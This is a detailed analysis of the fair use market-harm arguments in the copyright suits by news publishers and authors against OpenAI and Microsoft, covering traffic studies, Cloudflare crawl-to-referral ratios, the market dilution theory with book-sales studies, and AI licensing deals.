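OpenAI's main evidence that chatbots didn't cost publishers readers or revenue comes from Avi Goldfarb, an economist it hired for the case. He used data on individuals to study whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites, and found no effect.

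Data on individuals are much better than a publisher's total traffic for measuring whether chatbots reduce readership. A newspaper's traffic rises in an election year and falls when Google changes its search results, regardless of ChatGPT. A study of individuals can compare people who start using ChatGPT with people who don't, since the same news and Google changes affect both groups.

The main difficulty is that people choose when to start using ChatGPT. Someone who begins a desk job may start using it and also read more news at lunch. The extra reading could then hide a drop in news visits caused by ChatGPT. Economists have ways to reduce this problem, but OpenAI does not explain in its summary of the study which ones Goldfarb used.

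A finding of "no effect" also doesn't rule out an effect too small for the study to detect. If the margin of error was 5 percentage points, Goldfarb could have missed a 3 percent drop in visits caused by ChatGPT. OpenAI's summary gives neither the margin of error nor the number of people in the data.

Goldfarb didn't have enough individual data for the Center for Investigative Reporting or The Intercept, so he looked at their total web traffic instead. He found no effect either, but this is weaker evidence because many other things affect a site's total traffic. His study covers ChatGPT but not Copilot, so it is little help to Microsoft.

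The publishers' experts criticize Goldfarb's analysis, but OpenAI's public brief doesn't describe their objections. OpenAI says the experts offer no empirical analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT reduced the publishers' traffic. That is a serious gap, because the publishers have their own traffic records and have had a long time to prepare such an analysis.

The gap matters less if, as the publishers argue, the defendants have to prove the absence of harm. Even then, to win their own motion, the publishers would have to persuade Stein to exclude Goldfarb's study or to find that they win even if it is correct.

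If Goldfarb is right that total visits did not change, his result helps OpenAI on every version of the publishers' theory. ChatGPT may answer from its training or from articles it has just fetched, and its answers may contain facts or protected wording. In that case, none of these kinds of answers lost the publishers a noticeable number of readers. Even if visits had fallen, the publishers would still have to show which kind of copying was responsible.

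### The publishers' finances

OpenAI also points out that the Times's revenue has risen substantially since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025 and is on pace to reach 15 million by the end of 2027. According to PPC Land, it reported digital advertising revenue of $114.0 million for the second quarter of 2026, up 20.7 percent.

These results make it unlikely that ChatGPT has badly damaged the Times so far, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. The Times could have passed 12 million subscribers and still have 200,000 fewer than it would have had without ChatGPT. The advertising figure is better evidence of how many people visit than the subscriber count, because advertising income usually falls when visits do, but a publisher can also earn more by raising its ad prices.

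The evidence on Ziff Davis is mixed. Its revenue grew 3.5 percent in 2025. OpenAI says that Ziff Davis did not believe, as of its 2024 fiscal year, that generative AI had materially affected its business, and that it did not name generative AI as a material risk in its 2025 annual report. Public companies must disclose material risks to investors, so this evidence carries more weight than its lawyers' filings in the case. But OpenAI also describes an admission by Ziff Davis about the annual report, and what it admitted is redacted.

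On 6 August 2026, a month before the motions, Ziff Davis recorded a $54.8 million goodwill impairment on its health media business. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a business above the value of its identifiable assets, such as cash and trademarks. A company writes it down when it decides that the business is worth less than its accounts show. PPC Land reports that advertising revenue had fallen.

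The impairment helps the publishers' case because health sites answer the kind of question people now ask chatbots. But the $54.8 million is a drop in Ziff Davis's estimate of what the business is worth, not lost revenue. PPC Land does not say AI caused the fall in advertising, and if it did, Google's search summaries might have contributed more than ChatGPT. People also visit health sites largely for facts, such as the symptoms of a disease, so some of the loss might not count under the fourth factor.

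Redactions hide most of the other evidence. OpenAI quotes one of the publishers' experts on what happened to traffic at the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis after ChatGPT's release, but all three descriptions are blacked out. So are the trends in the Daily News group's digital subscriptions and The Intercept's donations. OpenAI also cites the Center for Investigative Reporting's finances after a merger in 2024. Those figures aren't public either, and the merger would make them hard to compare with earlier years.

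OpenAI's chronology of the case acknowledges that other news companies have had financial trouble over the past two decades, but says their concerns predate ChatGPT. That is a fair reason not to blame ChatGPT for every decline. But the earlier trouble also limits what OpenAI can infer from the Times's success, since a company that was already struggling might be easier to hurt.

### The age of the articles

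OpenAI also attributes the lack of measurable harm to the age of the Times's articles in the case, most of which it calls "literally, old news". More than 95 percent predate OpenAI's founding in late 2015, and two-thirds were published before 1981. OpenAI argues that even if people used ChatGPT to learn what those articles reported, they would still want today's news.

OpenAI's argument is persuasive for old articles such as a 1941 sports page, because readers are unlikely to cancel a subscription over ChatGPT's ability to give the result of an 85-year-old baseball game. But the remaining articles, up to about 300,000 of the Times's six million, include the ones readers are most likely to want. The percentages also cover only the Times. The other publishers own about 4.8 million of the articles in the case, and OpenAI doesn't give the ages of those articles in this argument.

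The age of the archive also makes Goldfarb's study a less direct test of harm from training. Most visits to a news site are probably for recent stories, so a fall in demand for articles from the 1970s would hardly change total visits. The publishers would need separate evidence about their archives to prove that loss. The argument about old news is much weaker for articles that ChatGPT or Copilot fetches from the web, since these are often fetched because they are new.

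### Clicks in Copilot and Bing

The publishers have better evidence against Microsoft. According to PPC Land, Microsoft's internal records show that links to the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis sites had lower click-through rates (clicks divided by the number of times a link appears) in Copilot than in conventional Bing search. Redactions hide the rates, so the drop could be small or very large.

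Microsoft can't easily dismiss the records as the work of a hired expert, because they are its own. They also compare two Microsoft products that can link to the same sites, while most traffic evidence in the case compares one year with another.

But the number of visits the publishers lost also depends on how many Copilot users would otherwise have used Bing. Suppose Copilot shows a Times link 1,000 times and gets 10 clicks, while Bing would get 50 clicks for the same number of appearances. If all those Copilot users would otherwise have used Bing, the Times lost 40 visits. If only half would have, Bing would have produced 25 clicks and the Times lost 15. If only 200 would have, it lost none. The publishers therefore need evidence of what Copilot's users would have done without it. They also need to account for users who didn't click because Copilot had already given them a fact.

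Microsoft can also argue that Bing sends most websites few of their visitors. *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), from SEOmator, which sells search marketing software, reports that Bing supplied 2.78 percent of referral traffic in October and Google 91.19 percent. The data come from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of websites. If a typical news site has a similar mix, even a steep fall in clicks from Microsoft would barely change its total traffic. That might not amount to a "meaningful or significant effect", although the harm could grow if more people switched to Copilot.

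### The crawl-to-referral ratio

The publishers also use figures from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, to argue that AI companies take far more from websites than they give back. The figures show the crawl-to-referral ratio, which is the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visitor it sends to the websites. According to Prince, Google fetched two pages per visitor in 2015. By June 2025, Google was fetching 18 and OpenAI 1,500.

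In 2015, Google sent back 50 visitors for every 100 pages it fetched. In June 2025, it sent back between five and six. OpenAI sent back about seven visitors for every 10,000 pages.

Cloudflare's published figures for the same month differ from Prince's. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) gives June 2025 ratios of 13.1 for Google and 1,655.9 for OpenAI. PPC Land's *Crawl to referral ratio* says Cloudflare has never explained how the two sets of figures relate. SEOmator collected the 2026 figures from Cloudflare Radar, the company's public data service.

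| Month and source | Google: pages per visitor | Google: visitors per 100 pages | OpenAI: pages per visitor | OpenAI: visitors per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, Prince | 2 | 50 | – | – |
| June 2025, Prince | 18 | 5.6 | 1,500 | 0.07 |
| June 2025, Cloudflare | 13.1 | 7.6 | 1,656 | 0.06 |
| January 2026, SEOmator | 3.7 | 27 | 1,308 | 0.08 |
| July 2026, SEOmator | 3.8 | 26 | 255 | 0.39 |
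| September 2026, SEOmator | 3.7 | 27 | 340 | 0.29 |
| October 2026, SEOmator | 3.8 | 26 | 782 | 0.13 |

The publishers' figures are therefore out of date, and both companies look better in 2026. Google's ratio was unusually high in the spring of 2025, rising from 3.8 in January to 22.5 in April before falling to 5.4 in July. OpenAI's ratio fell by about four-fifths between January and July 2026, while ChatGPT's share of all referrals rose fivefold, from 0.18 to 0.90 percent. But even at its best, OpenAI sent far fewer visitors per page than Google. Microsoft's ratio hardly changed, from 42 in June 2025 to 39 in October 2026, when it sent about 2.5 visitors per 100 pages.

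The October figure for OpenAI is misleading. Cloudflare counts a visit as a referral only if the visitor's browser sends a referrer header, a line of data naming the site the click came from. In October, clicks from ChatGPT mostly stopped carrying one. SEOmator noticed this on its own website because ChatGPT also adds a tag to its links. In the week of 13 September, 149 of 274 tagged visits had the header. In the week of 18 October, 3 of 601 did. ChatGPT was sending the site more visitors, but in Cloudflare's data it appeared to have almost stopped. One website can't show how widespread the problem was, but Cloudflare's weekly ratio for OpenAI rose from 361 to 1,995 over the same period.

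The header also causes a smaller, ongoing error. Belson and Rhea explain in *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* that clicks from Claude's app don't send the header, and that the same is probably true of other apps. Cloudflare's ratios may therefore be too high by an unknown amount.

### Why the ratio doesn't measure lost readers

Even an accurate ratio would not measure how many readers the publishers lost. If OpenAI fetched every page twice, its ratio would double even if publishers lost no visitors. PPC Land reports Cloudflare's estimate that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate consists of repeat visits to unchanged pages. *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays Cloudflare for hints about when pages change. Using these hints to avoid repeat visits could halve OpenAI's ratio without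 bringing publishers any more readers.

The ratio also combines crawlers that do different jobs. A crawler that collects training data adds to the pages fetched without directly producing any visitors. In July 2025, OpenAI's training crawler made about 86 percent of the requests from the company's three main bots, according to Cloudflare's figures. Removing those requests would reduce that month's ratio from 1,091 to very roughly 150, assuming all three bots fetched a similar mix of content. That is still much higher than Google's 5.4, so the publishers' basic point still holds. But 150 is a fairer figure for comparing ChatGPT's web search with Google's, though an imperfect one because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI.

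The ratios in the table cover all kinds of websites, and Cloudflare notes that they vary by industry. A ratio for the whole network could be quite wrong for the Times or The Intercept.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells websites tools for monitoring and controlling crawlers, and it blocks AI training crawlers by default for new customers' domains. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, credits these tools with giving publishers more power to negotiate with AI companies. A high ratio makes the tools look more necessary, which is a reason to check Prince's statements against the published data. The data are still useful, and they have also shown AI companies improving.

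The ratio supports an argument about fairness. Websites used to let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent them readers, and OpenAI sends them very few. Stein might consider this when he weighs the purpose of the copying. But under the fourth factor, the publishers need to show that they lost readers they would otherwise have had, which the ratio can't establish.

### Independent studies of AI answers and clicks

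Independent research gives the publishers stronger support, though most of it concerns Google, which is not a defendant. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a Pew Research Center report found that people were half as likely to click on a link when Google showed an AI Overview, a summary placed above its ordinary search results. Part of that difference may come from the kinds of searches involved. Google may be more likely to show a summary for simple questions, and people who ask them might not have clicked on anything anyway.

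A randomized study avoids this problem because chance determines who sees the summaries. PPC Land reports that researchers who ran such a study found that AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent. This is the best evidence that an AI answer can cause people to skip the original source.

Cloudflare's data on its news customers are consistent with that result. Google sent them 9 percent fewer visitors in March 2025 than in January, and 15 percent fewer in April, while it was expanding AI Overviews. The timing doesn't prove that the summaries caused the drop. Google's crawl-to-referral ratio was about the same in October 2026 as in January 2025, even though AI Overviews had spread widely in between, so someone who looked only at the ratio might miss the decline in publishers' traffic.

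Copilot resembles AI Overviews because it can answer questions that people would otherwise have typed into a search engine. The Google studies therefore make it more plausible that the lower click-through rates in Microsoft's records reflect lost visits. ChatGPT is less similar because people use it for many things they would never have searched for. A request for help with a cover letter, for example, takes no readers from the Times. Goldfarb could therefore be right about ChatGPT even if AI Overviews reduce publishers' clicks by two-fifths.

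The studies also suggest that Google could have caused a fall in a publisher's traffic since 2024. This makes it risky for the publishers to rely on a before-and-after comparison, and is another reason Goldfarb's data on individuals are valuable.

The publishers still have a legal reason to cite research on Google, because the Supreme Court said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* that the fourth fair use factor includes the harm that would result if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. ChatGPT's effect on news sites may be small while most people get their news through ordinary search. If every search engine answered questions the way ChatGPT does, the effect could be much larger, and the randomized study gives some idea of how large. OpenAI replies that widespread use of facts isn't legally harmful either. So the dispute again depends on whether the answers replace only the facts in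 the articles or their protected wording too.

Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School, however, found that publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land's account of the version revised in April 2026. An earlier version had put the loss at 23 percent of monthly visits for large publishers, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. The fall appeared in data on people's browsing, so it wasn't just the loss of bot visits. The researchers attributed it mainly to the publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers.

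OpenAI could cite this as evidence that chatbots help publishers reach readers. But the study covers AI crawlers in general, not only OpenAI's, and it measures what happens when a publisher blocks chatbots that people already use. A newspaper could lose readers to chatbots and then lose more by blocking them, because the answers would mention its competitors instead.

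## Whether competition from machine-written text counts as harm

Someone who buys a romance novel written with ChatGPT might otherwise have bought one by a human author. The authors suing OpenAI say this lost sale counts against the company under the fourth fair use factor, even if the new novel contains no sentence, character or plot from an earlier book. Their reason is that OpenAI copied their books to build ChatGPT. Judge Chhabria favoured this theory, known as market dilution, in *Kadrey*, and Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz*. The news publishers also rely on Chhabria's remarks, although the theory fits news less well.

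### How copying could lead to fewer books

The theory is that OpenAI copies books and trains a model on them, and people then use the model to write new books that copy nothing protected by copyright. Those books would compete for a limited number of readers, so human authors would sell less, and some would eventually write less or stop.

Authors can't sue the people who write or sell the new books, because those books don't infringe. Only the copying for training might require the authors' permission, so they have to attribute their lost sales to that copying. Section 107 requires judges to consider "the effect of the use" on the market for the original. The authors argue that the training is the use and the large number of new books is its effect.

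The authors may find it hardest to prove that copying their books gave the model its ability to compete with them. They say OpenAI could have built a model trained only on public-domain books. If that model could also write romance novels that people would buy, the authors would have faced a large volume of machine-written competition anyway. The authors respond that their books made the model's writing good enough to sell. Testing this would require comparing novels from a model trained on copyrighted books with novels from one trained without them.

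No single author can say that leaving their book out of the training data would have prevented the large volume of competing machine-written text. But the fourth fair use factor also covers the effect of widespread copying, so each author can point to the effect of copying books in general.

The theory would also protect some writers and not others. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study that the author plaintiffs later agreed not to use, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues accept that copyright law is not concerned with competition where there was no copying. Two novelists could therefore lose the same number of sales to machine-written books, but only the one whose work OpenAI had copied could count the loss as harm.

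### The case against counting it

OpenAI argues that a lost sale counts only if the competing work reproduces the author's expression. It relies on the Supreme Court's statement in *Campbell*, a case about a rap group's parody of a Roy Orbison song, that only market substitution counts as harm. The Court explained that a devastating parody, like a scathing theatre review, may kill demand for the original without causing any harm that copyright recognizes. This example doesn't fit machine-written novels well, because a reader can buy a new romance novel in place of an existing one, while a parody can put people off the original without replacing it.

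*Google Books* is a better precedent for OpenAI because it generally disregards sales lost when a snippet supplies a fact, which nobody owns. Nobody owns the idea of a young lawyer who discovers that his firm is corrupt, either. If a reader gets that idea from a new thriller instead of one of John Grisham's, OpenAI can argue that Grisham's lost sale should be disregarded too.

*NXIVM*, which limits the inquiry to the effect of using the plaintiffs' expression, is less decisive. The authors can argue that OpenAI used their expression when it trained the models. The critics in *NXIVM* published the passages they copied, so copying and publication were part of the same use. The court therefore had no reason to consider a case in which the defendant copied books for training and the competition came from the models' output.

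In *Sony v. Bleem* (2000), Bleem had used pictures from PlayStation games to advertise software that let people play those games on a computer. The Ninth Circuit held that sales Sony lost to the software itself didn't count as harm, because the software didn't use the copyrighted pictures. That reasoning helps OpenAI less than it seems to, because OpenAI used the books to make its product, while Bleem used the pictures only for advertising.

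*Sega v. Accolade* comes closer, because the games that Accolade made after copying Sega's code competed with Sega's own. The Ninth Circuit thought copyright should encourage this competition. But Accolade needed the code only to make its games run on Sega's console, and its own staff designed the games, whereas the authors say their books taught the model how to write.

Unlike the two Ninth Circuit decisions, *HathiTrust* is binding on Stein. In that case, the Second Circuit said that harm from a transformative use doesn't count because such a use doesn't substitute for the original. Read literally, this would exclude harm from competing text if Stein found the training transformative. But the *HathiTrust* defendants had built a search tool, and nobody could read its results instead of a novel, so the court's reason applies less clearly to a model that can write novels.

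OpenAI also quotes a copyright treatise by William Patry that calls the dilution theory "nuts". Microsoft says the authors have the law backwards, because new works that don't infringe are "the whole point of fair use". By that reasoning, evidence that a model helps people write more books should count in OpenAI's favour.

### The case for counting it

The Authors Guild relies on the statute's wording, which refers to the effect on the potential market and doesn't require a competing work to contain copied text. The Guild quotes Chhabria's remark that "indirect substitution is still substitution". A novelist who loses a sale to a machine-written book is harmed whether or not that book contains copied sentences.

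The authors also appeal to the purpose of copyright. The Second Circuit said in *Google Books* that the law gives writers control over copying so that they have a financial reason to write. The authors argue that writers lose that reason if developers can use their work to produce endless competing text.

Like Chhabria, Chakrabarty and colleagues reject the comparison with human learners because of the scale of machine writing. They mention a writer known as "Coral Hart" who reportedly published more than 200 romance novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies per book, which would be a poor result for an author who spent a year on each one.

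Scale matters less to the legal question than the authors suggest. Once a court decides that a kind of harm counts, the amount affects how much weight it gets. But OpenAI has a good point that a larger amount doesn't make a harm count if the law doesn't recognize it. The authors therefore need Stein to accept that competition from new works can count at all, and Chhabria's opinion is their best support for that. The US Copyright Office has also endorsed this theory, known as dilution, while United States (2026), a Justice Department filing, supports fair use. Rijo reported that several outside briefs attack dilution directly.

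OpenAI probably has the better argument under existing Second Circuit law. Its advantage is smaller than its brief suggests, because no binding precedent involved a product that could write complete works that compete with the ones its maker had copied.

### What happened to the authors' own sales

OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, looked for harm in the sales and prices of the books in the suit. He found no systematic drop in the sales trend after OpenAI launched its products, and no statistically significant effect on the prices of the books he checked. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and again found no significant difference.

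The last comparison is a poor test of dilution, although its control group makes it look like the most rigorous. A machine-written thriller competes with every thriller on sale, whether or not OpenAI trained on it. If such books cut the sales of all thrillers by 5 percent, sales in both of Leonard's groups would fall by 5 percent, and he would find no difference between them. His comparison is better suited to detecting harm specific to the copied books, such as people reading ChatGPT's summary of a novel instead of buying it.

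Leonard's study of sales trends could detect dilution, although other changes in the book market might hide it. His control-group comparison left out some of the asserted books, partly because they sold too few copies. If Chhabria was right that famous writers have little to fear, any harm may show up first in the less popular books.

Microsoft added its own sales evidence on 23 November. According to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026), the company told the court that print sales of 125 of the books, all published before 2017, declined more slowly after the launch of ChatGPT and Copilot than before. This is weak evidence, because a book's sales often fall quickly at first and then level off. If a novel sells 10,000 copies in one year, then 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,500, its annual decline slows from 40 percent to 17 percent even if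 AI has no effect. Print sales also might not reflect competition from cheap e-books.

Microsoft's economist, Catherine Tucker, cites research finding that the "overwhelming majority" of consumers wouldn't buy an AI-generated book even if it were much cheaper, though Microsoft's brief gives no percentage. The result depends on people knowing what they are buying. None of the books that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether they contained AI text, so a reader who would refuse a machine-written novel in a survey might buy one without realizing it.

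Some of the plaintiffs' testimony helps the companies. The playwright David Henry Hwang said he didn't believe the models were hurting the market for his plays, and Microsoft says several authors don't expect readers to prefer AI-generated books to theirs. OpenAI adds that the authors offer no empirical analysis to rebut Leonard's.

The plaintiff authors say they don't have to measure the harm to their market, because the burden of proof is on the companies and the Second Circuit let judges infer market harm by logic in the Internet Archive case. But the inference in that case was simple, since few people will pay for a book they can download free. It takes more guesswork to conclude that an unknown novelist's machine-written thriller will take readers from Grisham. The sales figures and the testimony suggest that the well-known plaintiffs have lost little so far. They are weaker evidence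 about future losses, which matter because the statute covers the "potential" market.

### The study the authors stopped relying on

The authors had cited one study that tried to measure dilution directly. Chakrabarty and colleagues took a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They ran AI-detection software on the full text of each book and matched the results to daily sales. They classed a book as having "substantial" AI text if the software flagged more than a quarter of it.

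| AI text detected in the book | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These figures cover sales up to 90 days after each book's release. The average book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as the average book with none. But the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning of these books made $643,000.

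The number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per book fell by more than half. Much of that fall may come from the sample, which contains only books released since January 2023. The books were therefore all new in the first quarter but mostly older by 2026. Older books usually sell less, so average revenue per book would probably have fallen even without AI.

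A second comparison avoids this problem by measuring each book's revenue only up to 90 days after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of eight genres overall, and in seven of eight among books with no detected AI text. This last result is the most useful to the authors, because poor sales of machine-written books can't have pulled down that average.

The study still doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, and the researchers call their comparisons "associational". They point out that revenue for human-written books rose 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, the genre that AI reached latest and least. This is consistent with dilution, but readers may just have wanted more fantasy. The study also can't show which company's model people used, so some of the novels may have come from a rival model such as Claude.

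The researchers also looked for unusual phrases that appear in only a few existing books. Among the 50 top-earning books in each group, these phrases made up 45.0 percent of the text of books with substantial AI text and 37.7 percent of books with none. If machine-written bestsellers contained copied protected passages, the copyright holders would have an ordinary claim of substitution and wouldn't need the dilution theory. But the researchers counted phrases as short as five words, and say their measure can't show copying from any particular book.

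OpenAI and Microsoft moved to strike the study on 23 September, saying the authors' lawyers had funded it. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn declarations, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). On 2 October the authors told the court that they would no longer rely on the study. Four days later, Stein granted the unopposed motion without deciding who had paid for the study, and barred the authors from citing it. He also struck a supplemental report by another of their experts, Michael Lasinski.

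The researchers' other connections justify a careful look at their methods. Tuhin Chakrabarty, the lead researcher, was an expert witness for the authors. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and a publisher that owns rights in books could gain from a ruling against OpenAI.

The authors lost an important part of their case on dilution. Their September brief accurately quotes a study as finding a "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books. It also says, apparently relying on the same study, that machine-written books are reaching the top of the Kindle market. That claim goes further than the data. The researchers ranked books only against others in their sample, so a book in the sample's top 25 could rank much lower on Amazon's own list.

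The order doesn't reject the dilution theory or exclude the authors' other evidence. Much of that evidence is redacted, including the share of new books that the authors attribute to AI. The study would also have been of limited help to Grisham, Martin and the other named plaintiffs, because almost all the books in it were self-published. It would have been more useful for showing harm to lesser-known novelists.

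### Whether people are writing fewer books

Economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel studied a larger part of the book market. Their sample had more than 333,000 e-books released between 2020 and 2025, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. They judged a book's quality mainly by how many readers had rated it. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Reimers and Waldfogel found the number of new releases almost tripled after 2022.

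Most of the AI books attracted few readers, but the gap between them and human-written books narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) also reports that the number and quality of human-written books stayed stable.

This is a problem for the last step of the authors' theory, because a loss of incentive should eventually mean fewer human-written books. It may be too early to see a decline, since a novel published in 2025 could have taken years to write. The finding is also consistent with the fall in revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues reported, because writers may earn less and keep writing. Lower revenue could still count as harm to the market for the authors' books, but they would have a weaker claim that training threatens the writing of new ones.

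### Cheap news articles

Machine-written news costs very little to produce. A million articles of 500 words each would take about 670 million tokens, at roughly four tokens for every three words. At $10 per million tokens, generating them would cost about $6,700, or less than a cent per article. Checking the facts would cost far more, but a website publisher who only wants advertising revenue may skip it.

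A model can't report on last night's council meeting unless it gets the facts from somewhere. A low-budget news site may therefore depend on rewriting other organizations' stories, which is lawful if it takes only the facts. The original newspaper could lose readers to the rewritten version, but it doesn't own the facts in its story. That makes dilution harder to claim for news than for novels, even though the economic threat to news may be more immediate.

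Breaking news also has a weaker connection to training than articles that don't need fresh reporting, such as a guide to choosing a laptop. A model could write such a guide from its training alone, and Ziff Davis earns money from articles of that kind.

Established newspapers also use these tools. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research that describes AI use in American newspapers as "widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed". Some of the machine-written text that competes with a newspaper may therefore come from other newspapers.

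Avi Goldfarb's finding that ChatGPT didn't reduce visits to the publishers' websites may not settle this question. If he compared people who adopted ChatGPT with people who didn't, his study would have the same weakness as Leonard's control group. Many machine-written articles in search results could draw both groups away from the Times equally, so the comparison would show no effect.

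## Whether lost licensing fees count as harm

Even if ChatGPT has not taken any readers from them, the authors and publishers say OpenAI deprived them of the fee it would have paid for permission to train on their work. In one way this is their easiest loss to prove, because AI companies have signed scores of licences since 2023. But an owner loses a fee only if the copier had to pay it, and Judge Stein is being asked to decide whether OpenAI did.

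### The circularity problem

Suppose a critic quotes a paragraph from a novel in a hostile review without paying the $50 the publisher would have charged for permission. The publisher is $50 worse off than if critics needed permission. Every fair use leaves some fee unpaid, which is why Chhabria said in *Kadrey* that counting lost licensing fees as harm is circular. OpenAI points out that the Supreme Court had warned of the same "danger of circularity" in *Google v. Oracle*.

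Some lost licence fees must still count as harm. According to Microsoft, some of the authors earn money from audiobooks, foreign editions and film adaptations. Those are licence fees too, and a studio that filmed a novel without permission couldn't defend itself by arguing that the author's claim to a lost fee is circular. Judges therefore need a way to tell which fees the copyright owner is entitled to.

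### Which fees the Second Circuit counts

In *Texaco* (1994), the case about the researcher who photocopied journal articles, the Second Circuit counted lost licensing fees as harm only if they came from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers already sold photocopying licences through the Copyright Clearance Center, a collective licensing organization, so Texaco had an easy way to pay, and the court counted the lost fees against it. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that this was circular because a licensing market would form only if courts rejected fair use, and courts were rejecting fair use because a market existed.

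In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the owner of the television comedy *Seinfeld* sued the publisher of a trivia book about the show and won. The court added in a footnote that copyright owners "may not preempt exploitation of transformative markets" by licensing them, but that remark did not decide the case because the trivia book was not transformative.

In *Bill Graham Archives* (2006), the publisher of a Grateful Dead history had offered to pay for concert posters, failed to agree on a price and printed them anyway. The posters' owner said it had lost the licensing fee. The Second Circuit found the use transformative and held that the lost fee didn't count as harm. It also said that a publisher's willingness to pay doesn't prevent it from relying on fair use. In *HathiTrust*, the court likewise rejected the argument that every scanned book was a lost chance to sell a licence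 for searching it.

The Authors Guild relies on *Texaco*, the Internet Archive case and a 2000 decision against MP3.com, which had copied CDs so that people could play their music online. The courts found none of those uses transformative, so the decisions are consistent with *Bill Graham*. If Stein finds training highly transformative, *Bill Graham* excludes the fees, no matter how many licences the authors can show. Otherwise *Texaco* applies, and the licences become good evidence of harm. Under these precedents, the weight of the lost fees depends heavily on the first factor, although the Guild calls them an independent reason to rule against OpenAI.

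*Warhol* complicates this because it treats transformation as a matter of degree, while *Bill Graham* treats a market as either transformative or not. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief from a group that represents copyright owners, argues that even a transformative purpose would not decide the outcome. If Stein found training only modestly transformative, he might give the lost fees some weight, but neither *Bill Graham* nor *Texaco* establishes how much.

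### What AI companies have paid for

By one count, content providers and AI companies have publicly disclosed more than 120 licences. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) gives a lower count, kept by Rob Kelly. Few of these deals have a published price. The prices below for the two news deals come from press reports, mainly in The Wall Street Journal, and the price for the book deal comes from authors who received the offer. Bloomberg identified Microsoft as the buyer of the books.

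| Buyer and seller | Year | What the buyer may do | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Associated Press | 2023 | Train on part of AP's archive | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, News Corp | 2024 | Use current and archived articles in answers and to improve its products | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology |
| Microsoft, HarperCollins | 2024 | Train on selected older nonfiction books for three years | $5,000 per book, split between author and publisher |
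| Amazon, The New York Times | 2025 | Train its models, and show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa | $20 million to $25 million a year |

The authors also say AI companies have spent well over $1 billion on licences for books or compensation for past training. Stein can learn little about voluntary licensing from that total if it includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which paid for pirated copies. Redactions hide most of the discussion of OpenAI's and Microsoft's own agreements in the authors' brief. In September, OpenAI said its partnerships changed nothing and that it would address them later.

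More deals followed the motions. In November, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paid AP. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* says Apple offered partnerships to more than 20 news organizations, on undisclosed terms, to bring their journalism to Siri users. On 30 November, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported a multi-year agreement between the two companies.

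The timing of the first deals helps OpenAI, because its AP licence, the first large one with a news organization, came in July 2023, after it had released four of the seven models in the case. Microsoft argues that a "potential" market counts only if the owner would have developed it regardless of the defendant's copying. The publishers can answer that *Texaco* also covers markets "likely to be developed", and that the licensing market did develop. OpenAI was already buying licences when it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

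### Training and live answers

Licences can cover training, live display in a chatbot's answers, or both. Deals often set one price for both, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of Amazon's payment to the Times is for training.

Kelly, who keeps the count of 99 deals, says training is becoming a smaller part of them. Apple's offer concerns what Siri can tell its users, and Ehsan links AP's deal with Anthropic to election night, which suggests Anthropic wanted current results more than old articles. Microsoft has also paid publishers, including Reuters and the owner of USA Today, for news in Copilot Daily, a spoken summary it introduced in 2024.

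This trend weakens the authors' claim that the market for training licences is "robust and growing significantly". Developers may feel less need to pay for training since the two California rulings, or they may already have the older text they want. Either way, a growing market for live news is poor evidence of a market for novels as training data.

The licensing market is much better evidence for the publishers' claims over fetched articles. Fetching a news story to answer a question about the news is less transformative than training, so the court is less likely to exclude the fees under *Bill Graham*. In *AP v. Meltwater*, Judge Cote counted lost licence fees against a news-monitoring service partly because the service's competitors paid AP for similar uses. If Judge Stein follows her, Microsoft's payments to some publishers for live news could help the other publishers show that Copilot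 used their articles in a market where Microsoft was a buyer.

### Whether the deals buy peace or access

Microsoft, citing a 2026 Tenth Circuit decision in a case against Netflix, says it is a fallacy to infer market harm from a company's willingness to pay. A developer might pay only to avoid a lawsuit. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, adds that a licence may buy access to text, such as articles behind a paywall, and that neither kind of deal establishes a broader market for training.

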